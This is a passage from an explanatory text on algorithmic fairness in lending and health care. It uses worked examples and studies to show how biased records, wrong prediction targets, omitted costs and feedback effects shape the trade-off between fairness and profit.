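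At 83%, a loan to someone in the band earns $15 on average instead of losing $25. The table is for a case where hardly anyone outside the band pays late, so the lender's other figures are correct.

| Rule | Loans to B's lower band | Profit the lender expects | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Demographic parity | 300 | $37,500 | $49,500 |
| Equal opportunity | 374 | $35,650 | $50,610 |
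| No constraint, late payers counted as repaying | 700 | $55,500 | $55,500 |

Parity raises profit by $4,500, because each of the 300 extra loans is worth $40 more than it appears to be from the records. Correcting the records would raise profit by $10,500. Both figures assume that late payment costs the lender nothing. If chasing a late payer cost more than $187.50, the band would lose money and the lender would be right to avoid it, although its current reason for doing so would still be mistaken.

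### Wrong targets, biased records and missing costs

This lender is trying to predict the right thing, repayment, but has a biased record of it. Police forces have a similar problem when they predict where crime will happen. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the law defines a crime clearly, but the data contain arrests and victims' reports, which depend partly on where officers patrol and who calls them.

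A firm has the wrong target if measuring that target perfectly would still not tell the firm what it wants to know. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might predict medical bills instead. It could record every bill to the cent and still pick the wrong patients. Some costs also never enter the objective, such as the cost of a lawsuit or of losing staff who think the firm is unfair.

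The remedies differ too. The lender should correct its ledger, the hospital should predict a different outcome, and a firm at risk of lawsuits should add their expected cost to its calculations. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that a fairness constraint may be ineffective or misleading when the recorded outcomes are biased, because most methods treat those outcomes as true. They recommend reconsidering what the model should predict. That can be hard to settle when the outcome is an expert's opinion. Radiologists, for example, routinely disagree about the same scan.

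### Errors that differ between groups

Let $p$ be an applicant's true probability of repaying, and suppose the records capture only a share $\beta_g$ of the repayments by people in group $g$. The lender sees a probability of $\beta_g p$ and approves the loan when

$$500\,\beta_g\,p - 400 \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge \frac{0.8}{\beta_g}.$$

If group A's records are accurate and $\beta_B$ is 0.9, the true cut-off stays at 80% for group A but rises to about 89% for group B. Someone in group B with an 88% chance of repaying appears to have a 79% chance and gets no loan, while someone in group A with an 81% chance gets one. The lender ranks the applicants in the wrong order, so it picks some of the wrong people even if it has a fixed number of loans to give.

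If $\beta$ is 0.9 for both groups, both cut-offs rise to 89% but the applicants' ranking stays the same. A lender with a fixed number of loans would choose the same people as with perfect records. A lender without a limit would wrongly decline everyone whose true probability is between 80% and 89%. It could fix this by approving anyone with a recorded probability of at least 72%, without finding out which records were wrong.

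An error shared by both groups can still harm fairness. If more of group B's applicants have chances of repaying between 80% and 89%, group B loses more loans. The error also preserves the order of applicants only if a higher true probability always means a higher recorded one. If late payment were most common among the most reliable borrowers, they could rank below people who were more likely to default.

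### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a wrong target. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

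The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

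The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

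The two findings are consistent because Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, lack of transport and distrust of doctors can still keep people from getting care. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits and more emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated their needs, much as the lender's records understate repayment in group B.

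Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients to see what a different target would change. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. For each algorithm, the table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and what share of those patients were Black.

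| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether fairness reduces utility here depends on what the programme is for. If its purpose is to find the most expensive patients, predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs captures about a quarter less in costs. If its purpose is to prevent emergencies, predicting avoidable costs captures 15% more of them than predicting total costs, and raises the share of Black patients by half. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and don't reduce costs overall, which favours avoidable costs or health as the target. Even then, the target that selects the most Black patients isn't the best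 at finding avoidable costs.

A more widely quoted estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no hospital would know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

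Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The model's inputs and training procedure stayed the same, and nobody imposed a fairness constraint.

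This is strong evidence that a reasonable-looking target can cause a large disparity. It's weaker evidence about business utility, because the study didn't measure how much money a health system would save or how much patients' health would improve. Even a perfect measure of illness would be only a proxy for which patients the programme would help most.

### A lender that paid its staff for the wrong outcome

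Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) had a measure of profit in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, their study of a British lender that made small, short-term loans. First loans averaged about £290, and the annual interest rate was over 600%. The lender's examiners decided whether to approve first-time applicants but had no say over the amount or the interest rate. They earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months.

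The lender made most of its money after the first loan, when customers in good standing borrowed more. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. The lender had a practical reason for ignoring later profit when it paid its examiners, since 62% of them left within six months.

Dobbie and colleagues wrote down a model of the examiners' decisions. Let $\pi$ be the long-run profit that an examiner expects from an applicant in group $g$, $\beta_g$ the strength with which that profit shows up in early results, $b$ the bonus rate and $t$ the cost to the examiner of approving a loan. The examiner approves when

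$$b\,\beta_g\,\pi \ge t, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \pi \ge \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}.$$

This has the same form as the cut-off for the lender with bad records. A low bonus rate raises the cut-off for everybody but creates no gap between groups with the same $\beta_g$. If $t/b$ is £50, an applicant from a group with a $\beta_g$ of 0.5 needs an expected profit of £100, and one from a group with a $\beta_g$ of 0.25 needs £200. People with unstable incomes might have the lower $\beta_g$, because they miss early payments more often than equally profitable customers do.

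To test for such a gap, the researchers compared marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would reject. An unbiased lender would earn the same from marginal applicants in every group. The lender assigned applicants to available examiners by rotation, which was close to random, so the researchers could use differences in examiners' strictness, as Li and colleagues did with screeners. The data covered 45,507 applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

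| Marginal applicants | Difference in long-run profit (standard error) | Difference in first-loan default, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with native-born | +£570 (£173) | −2.5 (11.4) |
| Older compared with younger | +£348 (£163) | −14.4 (10.4) |
| Women compared with men | −£10 (£128) | −8.3 (11.9) |

A marginal native-born applicant earned the lender about £197, so a marginal immigrant was nearly four times as profitable. Examiners were turning away immigrants and older people who would have earned the lender more than some of the people they approved. Dobbie and colleagues attribute this to the bonus scheme rather than prejudice, since the groups didn't differ significantly in default, the outcome that affected examiners' pay. But the default estimates are imprecise and, particularly for older applicants, don't rule out some prejudice as well.

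Comparing examiners also supports the explanation. The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a rejection rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth. The extra rejections cut the default rate by 2.3 percentage points but also cut profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than rejecting people at random. Using an algorithm to reject the same number by predicted long-run profit would have raised profit by £38 per applicant, or £33 without using nationality, age or gender.

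Dobbie and colleagues estimate that an algorithm trained on long-run profit would raise profit per applicant by 61% among marginal applicants and by over 21% among all applicants. They conclude that it could also eliminate the bias. Some of the gain probably comes from better prediction rather than the new target, because an algorithm trained on default also reduced default more than the examiners did, by 4.8 points compared with 2.3. Their profit figure is payments received minus money lent, so it leaves out operating costs. The gap for immigrants and older people remained when the researchers discounted those groups' future payments at a 50% higher rate to allow for extra risk.

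Competition may not drive out a lender that rejects profitable customers, although economists often argue that it should. A rival with high staff turnover has the same difficulty in paying staff for long-run results, and the bias against immigrants was about as large in London, where the lender had more competitors, as elsewhere. Automating the decision removes the problem of staff bonuses, but a firm can easily recreate it by training its model on whichever outcome arrives first.

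This is the clearest case here of one mistake reducing both fairness and profit. The remedy was again a better target, so the study doesn't show how a fairness constraint would have affected profit. It also doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have been better off with a loan at 600% interest.

### Trade-offs measured against biased labels

If a firm tests a fair model against the same biased records it used to train its original model, the fair model will look worse than it is. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argued in *Unlocking Fairness* that much research makes this mistake by citing biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then scoring the models against those labels.

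They used simulated data, which let them control the bias and see the original, unbiased labels. When they measured accuracy against the biased labels, fairness appeared to reduce it. The trade-off disappeared when they used the unbiased labels, and in some cases fairness and accuracy improved together. Demographic parity depends only on a model's decisions, so a firm can also apply it to a large population whose outcomes nobody has recorded. In their tests, this improved both accuracy and fairness.

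These results hold only if the true outcomes are compatible with the fairness standard. If the groups really succeed at different rates, parity still lowers accuracy somewhat when the labels are correct, and it still lowers profit somewhat when the lender counts its late payers properly.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reached a similar conclusion by mathematics. They measured how well the data separate future successes from failures with a quantity called Chernoff information. The larger it is, the lower the error rate that a good model can reach. When the scores of both kinds of people follow bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, it equals

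$$C = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

For example, let $\sigma$ be 1 and let half of each group repay. In group A, repayers score 4 on average and defaulters 0, so $C$ is 2. In group B's data, repayers also score 4 on average but defaulters score 1, so $C$ is about 1.1. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B, which approve 97.7% of A's repayers and 93.3% of B's. Equal opportunity requires lowering B's cut-off to 2, which raises group B's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

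Suppose the data on group B are biased, and an unbiased score would put its defaulters at 0 as well. A cut-off of 2 would then be the most accurate for both groups and also satisfy equal opportunity. The same rule therefore loses accuracy when measured on the biased data but not when measured on the unbiased data. Dutta and colleagues proved that an ideal dataset like this always exists.

The proof is of limited help to a firm because it doesn't show that the ideal data describe the firm's applicants. If group B's defaulters actually score 1, lowering the cut-off causes more mistakes. The firm would then need more informative data about group B. Dutta and colleagues also worked out when collecting such data would reduce the trade-off.

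### When no unbiased labels are available

A simulation comes with true labels, but a firm rarely has them. The hospital and the British lender were fortunate to have laboratory results and later payments already on file. An employer that knows its managers' reviews are prejudiced may have no other record of who did good work.

Even so, a firm can often work out how much measurement error would change its decision. The lender's band breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%, so parity costs nothing if 5 of the 25 recorded defaulters in every 100 borrowers actually repaid. The lender could check 100 default files from the band. If 32 of those borrowers had paid in full, as the 83% rate implies, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and the lender could be fairly sure that the true share was above the 20% needed to break even.

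Without such a check, imposing a constraint is risky. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) asked whether a rule that a firm trains on faulty data under a fairness constraint still meets that constraint when applied to real people. One of their fairness standards, equal false positive rates, requires a lender to approve the same share of future defaulters in each group.

| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
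|---|---|---|---|
| Records show some qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified | Still met | Still met | Violated |
| Records show some unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified | Still met | Usually violated | Still met |
| Scores understate the disadvantaged group | Usually violated | Usually violated | Usually violated |

A fairness constraint remains reliable if the measurement error doesn't change the numbers it depends on. In Blum and Stangl's model, randomly mislabelling group B's repayers as defaulters doesn't affect equal opportunity, but it distorts any rate computed from the recorded defaulters. Demographic parity counts only approvals, which labels don't affect. Errors in scores are worse because they can change who appears to be above the cut-off. Equal opportunity is then reliable only if the recorded scores of qualified people are accurate, and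 equal false positive rates are reliable only if the recorded scores of unqualified people are accurate.

The lender's error affects only the lower band of group B, so it isn't random across the group. The lender's equal-opportunity rule was meant to approve 69% of repayers in each group, but it approves 68% of those in group B. That shortfall is small, but a more uneven error would cause a larger one.

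Inaccurate records can reduce a firm's profit even when it meets a fairness constraint. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that when the records mislabel qualified people in the disadvantaged group, demographic parity and equal opportunity generally lead the firm to set its cut-offs too high for both groups. It then earns less than it would under the same constraint with correct records. In a simulation modelled on credit scores, they understated the scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Neither constraint held on the true data, and the firm's utility fell under demographic parity.

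That comparison is with the same constraint on good data, so it doesn't show that the firm would do better without a constraint. Some of the experiments suggest the opposite. On American credit scores, even fairly mild mislabelling led the unconstrained lender to reject every Black applicant, while each of the constraints prevented this. When the mislabelling was severe, requiring equal false positive rates could earn the lender more than having no constraint, although the resulting rule didn't actually equalize those rates. On census and German credit data, constrained models were sometimes more accurate on the correct labels than unconstrained ones.

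### Costs that never enter the objective

Even if the lender's records are correct, its figures may leave out what unfairness costs it elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues list damage to a firm's reputation, unhappy employees and less diverse teams. They cite research for several of these but don't estimate what any of them costs a firm that uses a biased algorithm. It is plausible that these costs exist, but without estimates a manager can't weigh them against the $7,500 that parity appears to cost.

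Customers sometimes punish a firm for treating them unequally. In *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair?*, Anderson and Simester (2008) ran a field test with a clothing catalogue that charged some customers more for larger sizes. Women who needed the larger sizes bought less when they had to pay the premium, which reduced gross profit by 6% to 8%. But those customers could see both prices on the page, whereas a declined loan applicant seldom knows how the lender treated anyone else. The loss also came from the customers who were charged more, so it is little evidence of whether other people would boycott a firm on their behalf.

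There is similar evidence about staff. *Fairness and Frictions* (Dube, Giuliano and Leonard, 2019) studies a large American retailer whose pay rules gave similar workers different raises for arbitrary reasons. Workers were more likely to quit when their colleagues earned more than they did, which supports the idea that unfair pay increases turnover. This evidence doesn't show whether a bank's employees would leave because its algorithm declines too many people in group B.

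Legal costs are easier to observe. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that its software automatically rejected older job applicants. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a class action alleging discrimination against Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included bias in its underwriting model.

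These sums come from the few cases that ended in a public settlement, and they leave out legal fees and the cost of changing a system. To use them, a firm also needs the probability that someone will take action against it. For the lender, a 1% yearly chance of a $750,000 payment would match the $7,500 cost of parity, if parity removed that risk completely. A 0.1% chance would justify spending only $750. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement in 2026 lowers that probability for American lenders.

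Omitted costs can also count against a constraint. Group-specific cut-offs carry legal risk, and applicants in group A may object if they learn that group B has a lower cut-off. Making more loans to people who pay late takes more staff time for reminders. A lender that adds the cost of a possible lawsuit to its objective has to add these costs too.

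## When decisions change the applicants: feedback through later outcomes

The lender's figures also leave out what happens to borrowers after they repay. In the original case, group B's lower band repays 75% of the time and the records are correct. Under demographic parity, the lender approves 300 people in the band and loses $7,500. On average, 225 of them repay. Suppose these 225 come back next year with a 90% chance of repaying, because they used the loan to pay for a training course or learned to manage debt by repaying it. The lender then expects to earn $50 on each, or $11,250 in total. It declines the 75 who defaulted, so they cost it nothing more. Everyone else comes back with the same chance of repaying as before.

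| Rule | Profit this year | Profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint in either year | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Parity this year only | $37,500 | $56,250 | $93,750 |
| Parity in both years | $37,500 | $54,375 | $91,875 |
| Whole band approved this year, no constraint next year | $27,500 | $71,250 | $98,750 |

If a dollar of next year's profit is worth $w$ dollars today, parity this year is profitable when $11{,}250w > 7{,}500$, so $w$ must be above two thirds. This weight has to allow for interest and for the chance that a borrower goes to another lender. Next year the lender has 525 good applicants in group B and 600 in group A. If parity still applies then, the lender has to make 75 more loans in group B to people who are still at 75%, which raises the threshold for $w$ to 0.8.

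The lender's objective covers one year, so the optimised objective still falls by $7,500. The gain appears in the other bracket of the identity, which measures the change in what the objective leaves out. As with bad records, the constraint only partly makes up for the omission. A loan to someone in the band loses $25 now and brings in an average of $37.50 next year, so a lender that weighted both years equally would approve all 700 people in the band.

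The result is sensitive to how much the repayers improve. Even if both years count equally, parity makes money overall only if their chance of repaying is above about 87% when they come back. At 85% they would bring in only $5,625, and parity would lose money overall.

The same figures could arise without the loans changing anyone. If the band always contained a mix of reliable and unreliable people, those who repaid once might repay 90% of the time and those who defaulted only 30%, which still averages 75%. The loans would then only have revealed who was reliable, as exploration does. The lender would earn the same as if its loans had made people in group B better borrowers.

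### Populations that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general form. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\theta)$ be the population that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one person $Z$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the population it produces:

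$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Ordinary training minimises the loss on a fixed population, so it can miss the model with the lowest performative risk. Firms usually respond by retraining on newer data. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable, which means no other model has a lower loss on the population it has produced. But another model might have a lower loss on the population that it would produce itself.

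Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1, the model predicts a success probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The last term is the effect of the prediction. Under squared-error loss, leaving out this effect gives $\theta = \mu$, retraining settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and performative risk is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the predicted probabilities of success for someone with $X=1$ are 70%, 75% and 83%, respectively.

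The 83% prediction is too high, because the true chance under that model is about 77%. The model still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict. An objective that rewards good prediction can therefore reward changing people, whether or not the change is good for them.

The lender's unconstrained rule is stable in this sense. It declines the 75% band, so nobody in the band changes, and retraining on next year's applicants produces the same rule. Even if the lender retrained every year, it could fail to discover the $11,250 it was missing.

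Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and the population responds only mildly to the model. They also proved that, under these conditions, a stable model (one that retraining no longer changes) is close to the best one. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a firm that keeps retraining also uses a model that is already out of date.

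### Improvement, stagnation and decline

Parity was good for group B in the example because the loans went to people who would probably repay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked when a fairness constraint helps the group it is meant to protect. In their model, a borrower with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment raises the score by $c_+$ and default changes it by a negative amount $c_-$, so a loan changes the score on average by

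$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big).$$

The scores of people who don't get loans stay the same, so Liu and colleagues calculate the change in a group's average score by adding up $\Delta(x)$ over the people approved and dividing by the size of the whole group. They call a positive change "improvement", no change "stagnation" and a negative change "decline". A constraint can also cause "relative harm", meaning the group improves less than it would under a lender that only maximised profit.

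In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan raises the expected score if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. The next table applies these numbers to group B, where 300 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 700 are in a lower band. Group A has the same mix as before but is nine times as large as group B. Parity again adds 300 loans in the lower band.

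| Chance of repaying in B's lower band | Score change per loan to the band | B's average change without a constraint | B's average change under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +18.75 | +15.75 | +21.4 |
| 60% | −15 | +15.75 | +11.25 |
| 40% | −60 | +15.75 | −2.25 |

If the band repays at 60%, parity causes relative harm, and at 40% it causes decline, because so many of the extra borrowers default. These results depend on the size of group A. Each additional percentage point of approvals adds 90 good borrowers from group A, worth $4,500 in total, and the lender will make ten bad loans to group B to keep them. If the groups were the same size, the lender would meet parity at either repayment rate by turning away good applicants in group A instead. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can harm a disadvantaged group if the group is a small enough share of the population.

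They plot the group's average score change against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. As the lender works down from the highest scores, the curve rises until the next borrower would lose points on average. Then it falls, possibly below zero. Both demographic parity and equal opportunity can put a group almost anywhere on this curve, and neither is always safer. Equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would, if profit maximisation already approved that group's future repayers at a higher rate than the other group's.

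A lender that only maximises profit never causes decline in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. The assumption holds for the lender in the example, which breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. If a repaid loan earned as much as a default lost, the lender would break even at 50%, and some profitable loans would lower the borrower's expected score.

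Liu and colleagues then used the same American credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, for white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, as in the example, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity left them about as well off as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered their average score. Such a bank breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment, so without a constraint it rejects many people who would benefit from a loan.

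A constraint is also less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates a group's scores and so lends the group too little. When the effects of a loan are predictable, Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct policy, which is to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. If that amount were $7,500, the lender would make 300 loans to the band if the band repaid at 75%, the same number as under parity, and none if it repaid at 40%.

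These results are about borrowers' scores, and a firm's profit can move differently. Over two years of equal weight, with repayers returning at 90%, a loan to a new applicant pays for itself when

$$500p - 400 + 50p \ge 0,$$

which means a chance of repaying of at least about 73%. The lender's break-even point is therefore 80% over one year and 73% over two, while the borrower's is 67%. Between 67% and 73%, a loan improves the borrower's score on average but still loses the lender money.

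### Dominated rules after deployment

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study the firm's trade-off rather than the group's scores. They ask whether a rule on the Pareto frontier today can end up worse than a fairer rule, for both the firm and the applicants, once each rule has changed the population.

In their model the firm sets a cut-off score for each group. Let $L$ be the firm's loss and $F$ a measure of unfairness. For each fairness weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the firm finds the rule $\theta_\lambda$ that minimises

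$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta) + \lambda\,F(\theta)$$

on today's applicants. These rules make up the menu from which the firm and its applicants choose before deployment. The firm then applies the chosen rule. Repayment raises a borrower's score by $b^+$, while default and rejection change it by $b^-$ and $r$, neither of which is positive. Everyone applies again, and the firm uses the same cut-offs on the new scores.

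A higher weight $\mu$ dominates $\lambda$ after deployment if its rule is at least as good for both the firm and fairness, and strictly better for one. Write $L_{\text{pre}}$ for the firm's loss on today's applicants and $L_{\text{post}}$ for its loss on the population that the rule produces. For the firm, the condition is

$$\big[L_{\text{post}}(\theta_\lambda) - L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_\lambda)\big] - \big[L_{\text{post}}(\theta_\mu) - L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_\mu)\big] \;\ge\; L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_\mu) - L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_\lambda).$$

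The right-hand side is the usual cost of fairness on today's applicants. The left-hand side measures how much more favourably the population changes under the fairer rule. A matching condition requires that rule to remain fairer as people's scores change. The inequality is an algebraic restatement of the claim that the fairer rule has the lower loss after the population changes, but it separates the cost a firm can see in its data from the effect it would have to predict.

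The lender's two rules satisfy both conditions. Without a constraint, its profit is $45,000 before and after. The parity rule approves everyone at 90% and three in seven of group B's applicants at 75%, chosen by lot. Its profit starts at $37,500. When the lender applies the same rule to the new population, 525 people in group B are at 90% and 400 are still at 75%, so profit rises to about $51,960. This gain of about $14,460 exceeds the initial cost of $7,500. The approval gap afterwards is about 10 points in favour of group B, compared with 30 points in favour of group A without a constraint.

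### Applicants at the break-even point

Valdrighi and colleagues proved that ignoring fairness, or giving it very little weight, is a dominated choice under fairly simple conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. Giving fairness more weight lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off, so the first people it brings in are just below the firm's break-even point.
2. These people cost the firm almost nothing today. If accepting them leaves them, on average, cheaper for the firm to deal with than rejecting them would, the firm's later loss falls.
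3. The fairer rule stays fairer. Someone the old rule rejected would still be below its cut-off next time. Under the new rule, a person who repays remains above the cut-off, and a person who defaults at worst ends up rejected, as before.

For a firm that gains or loses money only on the people it accepts, the benefit in the second step is

$$c_{FP}\,(\alpha^+ - \bar c),$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a default, $\bar c$ is the break-even probability and $\alpha^+$ is the chance of repaying next time for someone who started at break-even and repaid. If repayment raises that chance from 80% to 90%, the lender gains $400 × 0.1, or $40 per person. This equals an 80% chance of a repeat customer worth $50. Any improvement after repayment makes the benefit positive, however much a default lowers a score, because the firm can decline the people who defaulted.

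The theorem compares only losses after deployment, so it leaves out what the fairer rule costs in the meantime. This omission hardly matters for small changes. Suppose group B has 100 applicants at each percentage point of repayment probability around break-even, and repaying a loan raises anyone's chance of repaying the next one by ten points.

| Cut-off lowered by | Loss this year | Gain next year | Weight on next year at which it pays |
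|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $250 | $3,780 | 0.07 |
| 5 points | $6,250 | $14,580 | 0.43 |
| 10 points | $25,000 | $19,170 | 1.30 |

The loss grows with the square of the change, as it did on the Pareto frontier, while the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to the change. A small step towards fairness therefore benefits even a lender that cares little about next year, but a large step may not. The theorem shows only that some fairness weight above zero is better than zero.

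### Raising the worst-off group and equalising groups

The conditions also depend on how the firm measures unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues compare two measures based on how much rejection harms each group. The Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the harm to the worse-off group. The egalitarian measure is the difference in harm between the two groups. If every rejection is equally harmful, the lender's unconstrained rule scores 70% on the Rawlsian measure, which is group B's rejection rate, and 30 percentage points on the egalitarian measure.

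Turning away good applicants in group A does not reduce the Rawlsian measure, so a firm that minimises it never lowers any group's approval rate. But turning them away does reduce the egalitarian gap. The applicants excluded this way are just above break-even, and would have been slightly profitable now and more profitable after repaying. The firm therefore loses some profit in group A, and the egalitarian rule dominates only if the gain in group B is larger than that loss.

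The rule must also avoid overshooting, where the disadvantaged group ends up ahead. The lender's parity rule overshoots by about 10 points if the lender keeps its old cut-offs. A 10-point gap is still fairer than the original 30-point gap, but a larger overshoot could cancel the improvement. A firm can correct an overshoot by recalculating the rule for the new applicants, which the one-step model doesn't allow.

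If the firm counts only the rejection of people who would have repaid, as equal opportunity does, a further condition is that rejection must not lower scores more than default does. Otherwise, the firm could improve its fairness figures by rejecting people until they were no longer creditworthy, because rejecting them would then no longer count as a mistake.

### Simulations with credit scores

To estimate the size of these effects, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 loan applicants from the same American credit data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default cost the firm five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. They tried three values for the benefit of repayment and used the Rawlsian measure. The table shows the fairness weight below which every choice was dominated, and the cut-off for Black applicants at that weight. With no weight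 on fairness, the cut-off was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights dominated below | Cut-off for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants didn't change. The more a repaid loan improves a borrower's score, the further the firm can lower the cut-off for Black applicants and still have a smaller loss afterwards. The weights are harder to interpret than the cut-offs because the researchers rescaled the firm's loss and the fairness measure before combining them, so a weight of 0.19 doesn't mean the firm gives up 19% of anything.

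The simulations also assume that rejection lowers a score by 50 points. This seems harsh, since Liu and colleagues note that a declined application has only a small effect on a real score, but it doesn't affect the figures in the table. Rejected applicants in the model stay rejected whether they lose 50 points or none, and the firm neither gains nor loses money on them.

The result was the opposite under the egalitarian measure, where the firm's loss after deployment was lowest with no weight on fairness. When borrowers gained 75 points for repaying, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the profit lost on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants. Whether this feedback makes fairness profitable can therefore depend on which fairness measure the firm uses.

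### Accuracy gains from worse borrowers

A firm that measures its loss by accuracy can gain from fairness because lending can harm applicants in a way that makes them easier to predict. Any prediction about an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. Suppose the firm approves this applicant, and that repaying would leave their chance of repaying the next loan unchanged while defaulting would cut it to 20%. If the applicant defaults, the firm can reject them next time and be wrong only 20% of the time. Its expected error on the next decision falls from 50% to 35%, although the borrower is no better off in either case and may be much worse off.

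Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme version in which credit scores could never rise and fell by 150 points after a default. As they gave fairness more weight, the average creditworthiness of Black applicants fell and the firm's accuracy improved. Small fairness weights were again dominated. When they instead measured the firm's loss by profits and defaults on approved loans, the fairer rules never reduced it.

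This lending example makes the same point as the biased coin. It also involves two of the four assumptions together, because feedback makes the difference between accuracy and profit more damaging than it is in a fixed population. If a firm reports that fairness improved its accuracy over time, it should also check whether its borrowers became more or less likely to repay.

### Effects over several rounds

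An investment in borrowers may take more than one round to pay off. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) call people "investment candidates" if the firm loses money on them now but their scores rise on average, like those in the lender's 75% band. Their fairness constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the firm's decisions. In a single round, it can cost the firm almost all its profit, even when the groups start out nearly identical. Every profitable loan in their model also raises the borrower's expected score, so lending to the better-off group widens the gap that the constraint limits. They prove that simple policies of investing in people's scores can keep the price of fairness low over many rounds.

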